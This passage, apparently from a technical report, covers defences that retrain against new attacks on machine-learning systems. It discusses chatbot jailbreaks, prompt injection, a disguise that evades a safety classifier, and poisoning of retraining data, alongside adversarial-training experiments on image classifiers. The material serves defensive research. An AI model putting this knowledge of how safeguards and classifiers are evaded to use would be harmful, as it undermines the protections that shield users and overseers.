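# Defences that retrain against newly discovered attacks: how fast they recover and what it costs

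## What a retraining defence does and how its recovery is timed

A retraining defence protects a machine-learning system by retraining or patching it after an attack succeeds, so that the same method stops working. The defender assumes that some attacks will get through and watches for them. Defenders use this approach for image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing programs and the safeguards around chatbots. The usual attack on an image classifier is an adversarial example, a picture with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier label it wrongly. For a chatbot, it is a jailbreak, a request written to get an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent. AI agents, which read web pages and e-mails and act on them, also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that content to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

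The value of a retraining defence depends on how long each attack keeps working and on what the retraining damages. Both are easy to measure misleadingly, so definitions matter more than usual.

### Why defenders plan for recovery as well as prevention

The main reason to retrain against new attacks is that defences have not reliably prevented them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests the safeguards of advanced AI models, reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These are techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They are getting harder to find in at least some models. The time AISI's testers needed rose from minutes to several hours, roughly fortyfold, according to the UK government's press release on the same findings, *Inaugural report pioneered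 by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. For image classifiers, *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a benchmark on which the best defence reached 3.3% accuracy under the worst of a wide range of attacks.

Dai and colleagues also objected to the standard framing of the problem, in which the defender trains a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the error passes a set threshold. This framing doesn't cover what the defender should do next, although a company with a deployed product has to do something. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made a similar case for language models, noting that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

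Newer evidence is more favourable to prevention. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported running several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker with the same tools would have to spend more than 14,000 dollars to find one. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under 300 dollars each. FAR.AI calls the better result "not a certificate of safety", because its testers tried a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. Good prevention evidently makes successful attacks rarer and more expensive, which also leaves a repair team fewer to deal with. Developers tend to combine prevention with rapid response. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for example, lists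 rapid response beside real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

Retraining against newly discovered attacks works better for some harms than others. Peng and colleagues point out that if a single answer can do great damage, even a quick repair may come too late. Faster retraining does not remove this limit. The defender has a better chance when misuse takes a long series of exchanges, or when people test a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before they try anything dangerous.

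### One attack from discovery to release

A hypothetical company protects its chatbot with a safety classifier, or guardrail, which is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests to an AI system and its answers. At nine on a Monday morning, somebody finds and shares a way to disguise forbidden requests so that the classifier does not recognise them. The disguise works for three days without the company knowing.

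Suppose a company discovers a new attack on Thursday at nine, when a customer reports a strange answer. The company could also have learned of it from its own monitoring or a published paper. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the update process at the security firm Sangfor, where staff collect new techniques from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, recent preprints and security forums.

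Someone then has to confirm that the report shows a repeatable weakness and not a fluke. This takes time but keeps bad data out. An attacker who knows that a defender trains on incoming traffic can plant examples in it to damage the model, which is called poisoning. Ming and colleagues keep a human check at this point to make their system harder to poison.

The company then gathers or generates examples. A few real ones are rarely enough, so it has a language model write more, using the same disguise for different forbidden requests. It also needs harmless requests in the same disguise, because without them the retrained classifier may block everyone who writes that way. Sangfor's system produces about 4,000 examples per round, half of them harmless.

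After the repair, the company tests whether the model has lost abilities. Training on a new attack can weaken a model's resistance to earlier ones, which researchers call forgetting, and can make it wrongly flag ordinary requests. A proper test therefore covers the new attack, the old attacks and normal traffic. Under Sangfor's rule for automatic release, a model must have an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drop no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 falls both when the classifier misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. If the model fails, the company trains it further or gathers new examples. Users get no protection from the repair until the last step, when the company releases the model.

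Ming and colleagues put these steps at about 16 hours in total: two for confirmation and preparing the evidence, five for generating examples, three for checking them and six for training. Some repairs needed a further training stage, which brought the total to 24 hours. The count begins when staff take up the case, so it excludes any time the attack had already been succeeding.

### What the defender can change

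The quickest repair is usually a rule, such as a text pattern that blocks any request containing a telltale phrase. A rule can go live as soon as somebody has written and checked it, but it catches little beyond what its author had in mind. When Peng and colleagues compared repairs, text patterns did well against the attacks they had been fitted to, but their performance fell much more than a retrained classifier's once the attacks changed form.

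Changing a prompt is nearly as fast. The defender adds an instruction to the main model's prompt, or shows the safety classifier a few known attacks similar to the current request. Neither involves training. Effectiveness depends on how reliably the main model follows the instruction or the classifier generalises from the examples.

Retraining the safety classifier takes longer but can cover more variants of an attack, since a classifier can learn what they have in common. According to Ming and colleagues, industry favours this option because it avoids the expense of redoing the main model's safety training, which is stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A separate classifier can be far smaller (Sangfor's has 1.7 billion parameters) and runs alongside the main model without altering it.

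Changing the main model's weights has the widest reach, because the new behaviour applies wherever the model is used, with or without a classifier in front of it. It also takes the longest to test, because any of the model's other abilities may have changed. With an image classifier or a Go program, the model under attack is usually the only thing to retrain.

### Adversarial training

The standard way to retrain a model against an attack is adversarial training, which means training it on attacked inputs with their correct labels or responses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the mathematical form that most later work uses:

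$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. D is the population these pairs are drawn from, and E is the average over it. θ is the set of model weights. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may make, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount.

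For each input, the inner part of the formula looks for the permitted alteration that does the most damage. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that this worst case produces a small loss. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and training on the results. Nobody can compute the exact worst case for a large network, so the inner part is a search that moves the input in small steps towards higher loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks of the same general type would not do much better.

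If the loss is small for every alteration in S(x), none of them fools the model, but this guarantee does not cover alterations outside S(x). A model trained against faint changes in pixel values has no guarantee against images that someone has slightly bent or recoloured. For language, S(x) is hard even to write down, because it would have to contain every phrasing of every forbidden request. Defenders therefore train against the attacks they know and add new ones as they are discovered. Repeating adversarial training on a deployed model in this way is called continual adversarial training.

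The defender can retrain in several ways. Training a fresh model on all known attacks is thorough but slow. Fine-tuning the existing model on only the newest attack is quicker, but it can make the model less robust to earlier attacks, a problem known as forgetting. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) showed this in image classifiers. Replay is a middle option in which the defender mixes earlier attacks, or stand-ins for them, into later training.

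### Measuring the repair

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a particular attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is named. When there are several attacks, the strictest summary is union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. Union accuracy can be much lower than the robust accuracy for any single attack. For example, a model might classify 70% of images correctly under one attack and 60% under another, but only 40% under both. Its union accuracy is then 40%, which is also its accuracy against an attacker who can choose between the two attacks for each image.

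For safety classifiers, researchers more often report the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim) together with the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that a defence flags or blocks). Both are needed because a classifier that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but also blocks every harmless input.

Timing a defence requires two measures. Recovery time runs from the defender's discovery of an attack to the release of a working repair. The exposure window is the whole time the attack works, including the time before the defender knows of it. If an attack starts working on Monday at nine, and the defender discovers it on Thursday at nine and releases a repair on Friday at nine, the recovery time is 24 hours and the exposure window is 96 hours. Few repairs stop an attack completely, so both measures also need a stated success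 rate below which the attack no longer counts as working.

### Continual adaptive robustness

Dai and colleagues turned the idea of timely recovery into a formal requirement in 2024, under the name continual adaptive robustness, and the 2025 paper restated it more compactly. In the later version each attack P has a discovery time T(P), the moment at which the defender learns of it. K(t) is the set of attacks that the defender knows at time t, and the model in use at that time is h_t. The defender's loss is the average, over all inputs, of the worst result that any known attack achieves:

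$$\mathcal{L}(h,t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)} \ell\big(h(P(x,y,h)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

P(x, y, h) is the altered input that attack P produces from x when it targets model h, and ℓ measures the error on that single input. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this loss is 100% minus the union accuracy.

The definition then sets two limits, with δ_known smaller than δ_unknown, and a grace period Δt, the time a defender is allowed for restoring full robustness after discovering a new attack:

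- if the defender discovered any attack less than Δt ago, the loss of h_t must not exceed δ_unknown;
- at all other times it must not exceed δ_known.

Suppose the limits are 40% and 70% and the grace period is one day. Union accuracy must then normally stay at or above 60%, but may fall to 30% for a day after each discovery. A model that collapses entirely under an unfamiliar attack fails even the looser limit at the moment of discovery, before any repair could have begun, so initial training that carries over to new attacks also helps a defence meet the definition.

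Recovery time starts when the defender learns of the attack, so it leaves out any earlier harm. In the invented case, K(t) does not include the disguise from Monday to Thursday, so the company satisfies the definition even while attackers get through. At nine on Thursday its measured loss jumps, although the model has not changed. A defender who searches less thoroughly for attacks therefore does better by this standard.

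The 2024 version was stricter here. It tracked the attacker's knowledge separately and required the error over the attacker's whole set to stay within the looser limit, even while the attacker had a method that the defender did not know. This capped the rate of harm before discovery but set no deadline for discovery. The 2024 version also required the error on clean inputs to stay below a third threshold, δ_c, at all times. The 2025 restatement has no such condition, so a defender could in principle satisfy the 2025 version with very poor accuracy on clean inputs.

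The same 2024 paper defines a harder goal, adversarial resilience, in which Δt runs from the moment the attacker gains the new method. By that standard, with a one-day grace period, the company has already failed on Tuesday morning. The defender also has to learn from attacked inputs encountered in use, without their correct labels or unaltered originals, whereas continual adaptive robustness assumes that the defender learns how the attack works and can generate its own examples. Dai and colleagues offered continual adaptive robustness as a practical simplification of adversarial resilience. Starting the clock at discovery seems fair for judging a repair process, since nobody can repair an unknown weakness, but it is the wrong way to judge how well users were protected.

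The looser limit applies whenever any attack has been discovered within the grace period Δt, so if new attacks arrive more often than once per grace period, the stricter limit never takes effect. Sangfor had to deal with 15 new threats in about two months, or one every four days. At that rate, the stricter limit would apply some of the time with a one-day grace period, but almost never with a two-week one.

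### An invented week of attacks and repairs

A rough calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how speed and precision trade off. It covers the week (168 hours) after an attack is discovered. Attackers make 200 attempts an hour, and 120 of them (60%) succeed before any repair. Users send one million harmless requests a day, about 41,667 an hour, and the calculation counts only those that the repair newly blocks.

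The company can release a broad fix at hour 4, perhaps a rule that blocks anything resembling the disguise. This fix cuts the attack success rate to 10% (20 successful attacks an hour) and blocks 0.5% of harmless requests (about 208 an hour). A careful fix, a retrained and tested classifier, is ready at hour 24. It cuts the success rate to 5% (10 successful attacks an hour) and blocks 0.05% of harmless requests (about 21 an hour).

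| Plan | Successful attacks | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Broad fix only | 4 × 120 + 164 × 20 = 3,760 | 164 × 208.3 ≈ 34,200 |
| Careful fix only | 24 × 120 + 144 × 10 = 4,320 | 6 × 500 = 3,000 |
| Broad fix, replaced by the careful one at hour 24 | 4 × 120 + 20 × 20 + 144 × 10 = 2,320 | 20 × 208.3 + 6 × 500 ≈ 7,200 |

With no repair at all, 20,160 attacks would succeed. Replacing the broad fix with the careful one prevents more attacks and blocks fewer requests than keeping the broad fix all week. Compared with waiting for the careful fix, replacement prevents 2,000 more attacks and blocks about 4,200 more requests, or roughly two per attack prevented. Keeping the broad fix all week prevents only 560 more attacks than waiting, and blocks about 56 more requests for each one. Real defenders also start broad. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's classifiers a larger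 safety margin than those of its other models, and noted that the classifiers might change with feedback.

Which of the two single fixes lets fewer attacks through depends on the period measured and on how soon the careful fix is ready. The broad fix lets fewer through over one week, but after 224 hours, a little over nine days, the careful fix has the lower total. If the careful fix had been ready before about hour 19, it would have had the lower total within the week.

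The constant success rates are probably the least realistic assumption. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) recounts that defences that did well on fixed sets of attacks have failed once attackers could adapt to them. An attacker who reads the responses can learn where a defence is weak. If attackers pushed success against the broad fix back up to 30% after the first day, keeping that fix all week would let 9,520 attacks through. The combined plan limits this risk to 20 hours, but attackers might also learn something in those hours that helps them against the careful fix. The plan's advantage over waiting disappears if their success against the careful fix ends up near 12% instead of 5%.

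The calculation also assumes that work on the broad fix does not delay the careful one. Each hour of delay would add 10 successful attacks and nearly 190 blocked requests, so the combined plan would remain the better choice even after a fairly long delay. Forgetting could do more damage, because a repair that reopened an older weakness would lead to successful attacks that are not counted in the table. A fix rushed out in four hours has had the least testing for this problem.

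Finally, the table gives all successful attacks equal weight and leaves out any before Thursday. If one in a thousand were catastrophic, the 480 before the broad fix might matter more than all the later ones. If attackers had attacked at the same rate since Monday morning, 8,640 attacks would have succeeded before the company knew of any, which is more than the week's total under any of the three plans.

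## Image classifiers fine-tuned on one new attack at a time

Continual adaptive robustness sets a deadline for recovering from each new attack but doesn't specify how to retrain. In a 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues tested several retraining methods on image classifiers. They trained a model against one attack, then introduced three more one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each, a procedure they call continual robust training. The defender could generate as many examples of each attack as training required.

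### Four attacks and three ways to fine-tune

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacks came in this order:

- **Total change** (ℓ2 in the literature). The attacker may alter any of the numbers, but the square root of the summed squared changes must not exceed 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps for each number.
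- **Warping** (StAdv). The attacker shifts parts of the picture slightly, as if bending the paper it is printed on.
- **Per-pixel change** (ℓ∞). The attacker may alter every number at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps.
- **Recolouring** (ReColor). The attacker changes the colours of the picture, for example by turning one shade of green into another.

The defender knew about total change from the start and trained against it for 100 passes through the training pictures, then used ten passes for each later update. Dai and colleagues compared three strategies for choosing what to train on. "Newest only" uses only the latest attack to become known. "Worst known" applies every known attack to each picture and trains on the most damaging version. "Sampled", which they adapted from earlier work by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, uses one known attack per batch of pictures and more often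 picks attacks that the model currently handles badly. If the model errs on 30% of pictures under one attack and 60% under another, it trains on the second attack two-thirds of the time. Worst known and sampled are both forms of replay.

The table gives the results in per cent. Union accuracy covers only the attacks known at that stage. The hours include only the training part of a recovery.

| Latest known attack | Strategy | Clean | Total change | Warping | Per-pixel | Recolouring | Union | Hours |
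|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | Initial training | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 | 8.68 |
| Warping | Newest only | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 | 2.78 |
| | Worst known | 83.73 | 57.07 | 58.67 | 12.51 | 49.03 | 51.32 | 4.00 |
| | Sampled | 84.70 | 57.88 | 54.27 | 14.38 | 51.08 | 48.13 | 2.40 |
| Per-pixel | Newest only | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.95 | 1.57 |
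| | Worst known | 83.16 | 65.63 | 56.68 | 36.90 | 65.69 | 35.18 | 5.62 |
| | Sampled | 85.05 | 67.30 | 48.07 | 33.38 | 62.52 | 28.96 | 2.27 |
| Recolouring | Newest only | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 | 3.11 |
| | Worst known | 83.64 | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 36.02 | 8.45 |
| | Sampled | 86.64 | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 | 2.34 |

Fine-tuning on warping alone raised accuracy under warping from 2.08% to 54.50% in under three hours. But clean accuracy fell from 91.17% to 80.89%, and accuracy under the original attack fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. The classifier also lost nearly all its resistance to per-pixel change, which it had not yet been trained to resist.

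The next update, on per-pixel change alone, brought accuracy under total change back to 70.53%, presumably because the two attacks are close relatives. Warping is a different kind of alteration, and there the model lost 43.33 points of the 52.42 it had just gained. (The paper's text gives the loss as 43.42 points, which does not match its table.)

From one update to the next, the newest-only model's clean accuracy rose from 80.89% to 87.99% to 90.41%, while its union accuracy fell from 41.05% to 7.95% to 2.49%. Its final clean accuracy was less than a point below where it started, but an attacker free to choose among the four attacks would have fooled it on 97 or 98 pictures in every hundred. A company that watched only clean accuracy would have seen a steady recovery. Testing the newest attack would not have revealed the fall in union accuracy either, since the model classified 69.03% of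 recoloured pictures correctly. The average accuracy over all four attacks was 42.26%, which also looks tolerable.

The same network architecture can resist warping along with the other attacks, since under the worst-known strategy it still classified 57.53% of warped pictures correctly at the end. Most of the loss therefore comes from training on one attack at a time, and a smaller part from a conflict between the attacks. This is consistent with a preliminary experiment in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), where fine-tuning against individual attacks lowered the sum of the model's robust accuracies.

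Replay takes time, and how much depends on the strategy. Worst-known updates took 4.00, 5.62 and then 8.45 hours, because every picture must be attacked in every known way and the number of known attacks keeps growing. A defender who uses this strategy for years will recover more slowly from each new attack. Sampled updates stayed near 2.3 hours however many attacks were known, but the final union accuracy was 6.58 points lower.

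### A penalty on movement in the output scores

Dai and colleagues then added a term to the training loss. A classifier like theirs produces ten scores for each picture, called logits, one for each class, and answers with the class that scores highest. The added term, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, penalises the model according to how far an attack can move these scores:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{adversarial training loss}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

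Here h(x) is the list of scores for picture x, C(x) is the set of altered versions that the attack allows, m is the number of training pictures, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between two lists of scores. For example, if an attack lowers a picture's "cat" score from 4 to 2.5 and raises its "dog" score from 1 to 2, the model still classifies it as "cat", but the scores have moved by about 1.8. The penalty encourages smaller changes during training. To save time, the search for the altered version that moves the scores most takes only one step.

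The justification is the paper's Theorem 3.1, which limits how much worse a model can do under one attack than under another. With probability at least 1 − ρ over a random sample of n pictures,

$$\mathcal{L}_1(h)-\mathcal{L}_2(h)\;\le\; M_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

$$D=M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

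𝓛₁ and 𝓛₂ are the model's average losses under the two attacks, where attack 1 is the more damaging. C₁ and C₂ are the alterations each attack allows. M₁ is the most the loss can change when the scores move by one unit, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. D accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. With losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 pictures and ρ at 5%, D is about 0.014.

The proof relies on both attacks starting from the same original picture. The scores of the two altered versions therefore differ by at most the sum of their distances from the original's scores. The losses then differ by at most M₁ times that sum. Averaging over the sample and adding D gives the result.

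The penalty directly reduces only one of the two distances on the right-hand side. During initial training, this is the distance for the known attack, so reducing it lowers the limit on how much worse any unknown attack could be. During fine-tuning, it is the distance for whichever attack the current batch uses. The method assumes that a model whose scores hardly change under one attack will also be steadier under others. This does not follow from the theorem.

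The theorem limits the difference in loss between two attacks, but a model can make that difference small by doing equally badly under both. A classifier that gave every picture the same scores would have a penalty of zero and be right one time in ten. A companion result similarly limits the gap between clean loss and loss under the worse of two attacks, but training could close that gap by making clean performance worse. The theorem also compares two attacks on a single model, whereas forgetting is a change between the model before an update and the model after it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not extend to that comparison. Finally, the theorem requires a loss with a limited slope, which the count of errors lacks because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so the limit does not carry over directly to accuracy.

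Their measurements are more reassuring than the theorem alone. While fine-tuning a model on warping, they tracked how far its scores moved and the gap between clean loss and worst-case loss. Both measures rose together, and both stayed lower with the penalty. Worst-case loss rose without the penalty, whereas clean and worst-case loss both fell with it, so at least in this case the penalty did not narrow the gap merely by worsening clean performance.

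### Results with the penalty and its price in advance

Dai and colleagues repeated the sequence with the penalty in both initial training and fine-tuning, for two of the three strategies.

| Latest known attack | Strategy, with penalty | Clean | Total change | Warping | Per-pixel | Recolouring | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | Initial training | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 69.84 | 17.17 |
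| Warping | Newest only | 87.24 | 62.22 | 61.50 | 21.40 | 70.87 | 55.04 | 4.24 |
| | Sampled | 86.03 | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 55.83 | 3.47 |
| Per-pixel | Newest only | 88.74 | 69.15 | 47.33 | 42.08 | 68.62 | 36.66 | 2.26 |
| | Sampled | 86.57 | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.68 | 2.87 |
| Recolouring | Newest only | 90.45 | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 | 4.24 |
| | Sampled | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 3.35 |

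With the penalty, fine-tuning on warping alone reduced accuracy under the original attack by 7.62 points instead of 24.25, and clean accuracy by 2.19 points instead of 10.28. The next update reduced accuracy under warping by 14.17 points instead of 43.33. The penalty slowed forgetting but did not stop it. By the end, the newest-only model's union accuracy had fallen to 19.20%, and its clean accuracy of 90.45% still did not indicate the decline. Replay still helped more than the penalty, with sampled updates reaching 29.44% union accuracy without the penalty and 34.92% with it. Later researchers have also tried changing the model's structure. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, proposes routing inputs among specialised components to limit forgetting.

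These comparisons combine the penalty's effects in initial training and in fine-tuning, because every penalised update started from the penalised initial model. That model already classified 48.23% of warped pictures correctly before it had trained on any, against 2.08% for the ordinary one. Separate experiments suggest that the penalty helps in both stages. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, Dai and colleagues applied the penalty only during fine-tuning, for 144 pairs of first and second attacks. Union accuracy improved for most pairs, by up to 8.66 points, but clean accuracy tended to fall.

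The warping and recolouring figures are probably less reliable than the others. The testers used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, for the two pixel attacks, but a single 20-step search for warping and recolouring. A stronger search might find more failures.

Much of the penalty's downside comes during initial training, before any new attack appears. Initial training took 17.17 hours with the penalty and 8.68 without it, and clean accuracy was 1.74 points lower with it. An appendix to the same paper lists the same accuracies for these two models but gives training times of 11.15 and 8.35 hours, so the penalty may have added closer to three hours than eight and a half. Each sampled update also took 0.60 to 1.07 hours longer with the penalty.

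In return, the defender starts each recovery from a better position, as the two models' first results under warping show. This advantage is smaller when the range of possible attacks is wide. In a test with twelve attacks and a weaker penalty, union accuracy rose only from 0.10% to 5.94%.

The unpenalised worst-known strategy took 26.75 hours for initial training and three updates, and ended with 36.02% union accuracy, while penalised sampling took 26.86 hours and ended with 34.92%. However, the penalty shifts training time from the updates to the period before deployment. The last update took 3.35 hours with penalised sampling, compared with 8.45 hours for the worst-known strategy. Penalised sampling also finished with nearly four points more clean accuracy. A defender with a short grace period would have good reason to prefer it, despite its slightly lower union accuracy.

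### Fine-tuning against training from scratch

An alternative to fine-tuning is to train a new model on all known attacks whenever a new one is discovered. On CIFAR-10 with all four attacks, training from scratch on the worst attack for each image took 61.09 hours and gave the highest union accuracy, 37.44%, 2.52 points above penalised sampling. Training from scratch on one randomly chosen attack per batch took 13.15 hours, about half the combined time of penalised sampling and its initial training, but its union accuracy was 30.76%. Penalised sampling had the best average accuracy over the four attacks, 58.85%, compared with 54.50% for the best model trained from scratch.

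Total hours are a poor guide to recovery time, though. A defender who already has a deployed model needs 3.35 hours to add the fourth attack by penalised sampling, and at least 13.15 hours to retrain from scratch. This comparison understates fine-tuning's time advantage, because Dai and colleagues counted all ten passes of fine-tuning but counted training from scratch only up to the pass that gave the best model. Longer fine-tuning narrows the remaining gap in accuracy. With 25 passes per update, penalised sampling reached 36.83% accuracy, and the last update took 7.78 hours.

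The other two datasets are less favourable to fine-tuning. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes. The table shows final union accuracy for the same order of attacks, with the hours spent on the last update, or on training a whole new model, in brackets.

| Dataset | Sampled | Sampled, with penalty | Worst known | From scratch, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
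| CIFAR-10 | 29.44 (2.34) | 34.92 (3.35) | 36.02 (8.45) | 37.44 (61.09) |
| ImageNette | 36.31 (0.45) | 42.62 (0.53) | 41.40 (1.31) | 55.31 (14.60) |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.57 (2.42) | 8.11 (3.42) | 14.55 (8.61) | 18.74 (101.43) |

On ImageNette the penalty helped, but training from scratch was still 12.69 points ahead. On CIFAR-100 the penalty made the final result worse. In initial training there, before warping was a known attack, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 4.22 points and raised accuracy under warping only from 4.21% to 6.16%. Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks at once is hard on this dataset, where even clean accuracy stays between 60% and 70%. A method that works on ten classes may therefore fail on a hundred, and most real classifiers face harder problems than CIFAR-10.

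The choice of initial attack also affects the results. When the CIFAR-10 sequence began with per-pixel change, worst-known fine-tuning ended at 41.48% union accuracy, better than training from scratch. On ImageNette, a model trained only on per-pixel change, without the penalty, already had 50.32% union accuracy over all four attacks. Three sampled updates raised this to 50.55%, too small a gain to justify the work. A good choice of initial attack can evidently improve accuracy more than several later updates, but a defender has to make it before knowing which attacks will follow. Dai and colleagues leave open how to choose the initial attack and whether fine-tuning or training from scratch is better in general.

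### Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

Every defended model in these experiments was less accurate on ordinary pictures than an undefended one would be. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that it can be, using a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

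Each input in their problem belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other features are weak. In an example with 10,000 weak features, each is a random number with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 and an average of +0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1. A single weak feature says almost nothing about the class, but the average of all 10,000 has a spread of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time.

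An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 hardly changes the strong feature, since it is either +1 or −1. But the attacker can shift each weak feature's average from +0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the weak features will then be wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Every classifier faces this trade-off. To do better than 95% on clean inputs, it must correctly classify some of the 5% whose strong feature points to the wrong class, and to do that it has to rely on the weak features instead. The attacker can make an ordinary input look exactly like one of these exceptions from the other class, and the classifier will then misclassify it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this problem. A clean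 accuracy of 96% therefore allows at most 76% robust accuracy, and 99% allows at most 19%. More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the data distribution.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into two parts: the share of inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack, and the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across it. The paper's training method, TRADES, penalises the difference between the model's predictions for an original input and for its attacked version. The weight of this penalty can be adjusted to trade one kind of error against the other. Dai and colleagues use a similar penalty, but theirs measures the straight-line distance between scores, while TRADES usually compares predicted probabilities.

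The constructed problem proves that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can exist, but not that one exists for photographs. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on photographs seems possible in principle. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a classifier trained to be robust would lose the last few points of benchmark accuracy, which depend on those features.

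Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) gave a mathematical reply in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They consider two-class problems in which the classifier may take any shape. They prove that if the attacker can move inputs by a distance ε, the boundary of the best robust classifier stays within a fixed multiple of √ε of the boundary that is best for clean accuracy, or within a fixed multiple of ε if the latter boundary is smooth. The damage from robust training therefore shrinks to zero as the attack gets weaker. They attribute earlier negative results to classifiers that were too simple.

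The example above still holds despite that explanation. Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues keep the data fixed and let the attack shrink, while Tsipras and colleagues set the attack at twice the size of the weak signals it has to overturn. The newer result also measures distance between boundaries, which does not translate directly into points of accuracy. With finite data, it needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives more than 10^4,600 examples.

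*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined training pictures so close to the decision boundary that an attack at a tenth of full strength could change how the model classified them. Varying the strength of the attacks on these pictures during training changed clean accuracy but barely affected robust accuracy, whereas weakening the attacks on all the other pictures seriously reduced robustness. Some of the usual loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from the training method and brings no gain in robustness. Dai and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. After the last update, penalised sampling beat ordinary sampling on both clean accuracy (87.62% against 86.64%) and union accuracy (34.92% against 29.44%), so ordinary sampling had not reached the limit of what is possible.

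Published robust models still have lower clean accuracy than undefended ones on average, but the gap varies widely. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. For CIFAR-10 models trained against attacks that limit the total change to an image, at the strength Dai and colleagues used, clean accuracy averaged 3.50 points below that of an undefended model with the same or a similar architecture. The most robust of these models had 87.28% robust accuracy and 95.51% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of the undefended model it was compared with, but that model was a stand-in with a related architecture. For CIFAR-100 models trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the average gap in clean accuracy was 17.47 points.

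Bunzel also lists a clean accuracy of 96.0% for an undefended CIFAR-10 model with the architecture that Dai and colleagues used. Their penalised, sampled model ended up 8.38 points below that. Ordinary adversarial training against the first attack accounts for 4.83 of those points, the penalty in initial training for 1.74, and the three updates together for only 1.81.

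## Image classifiers updated from a few examples and little stored data

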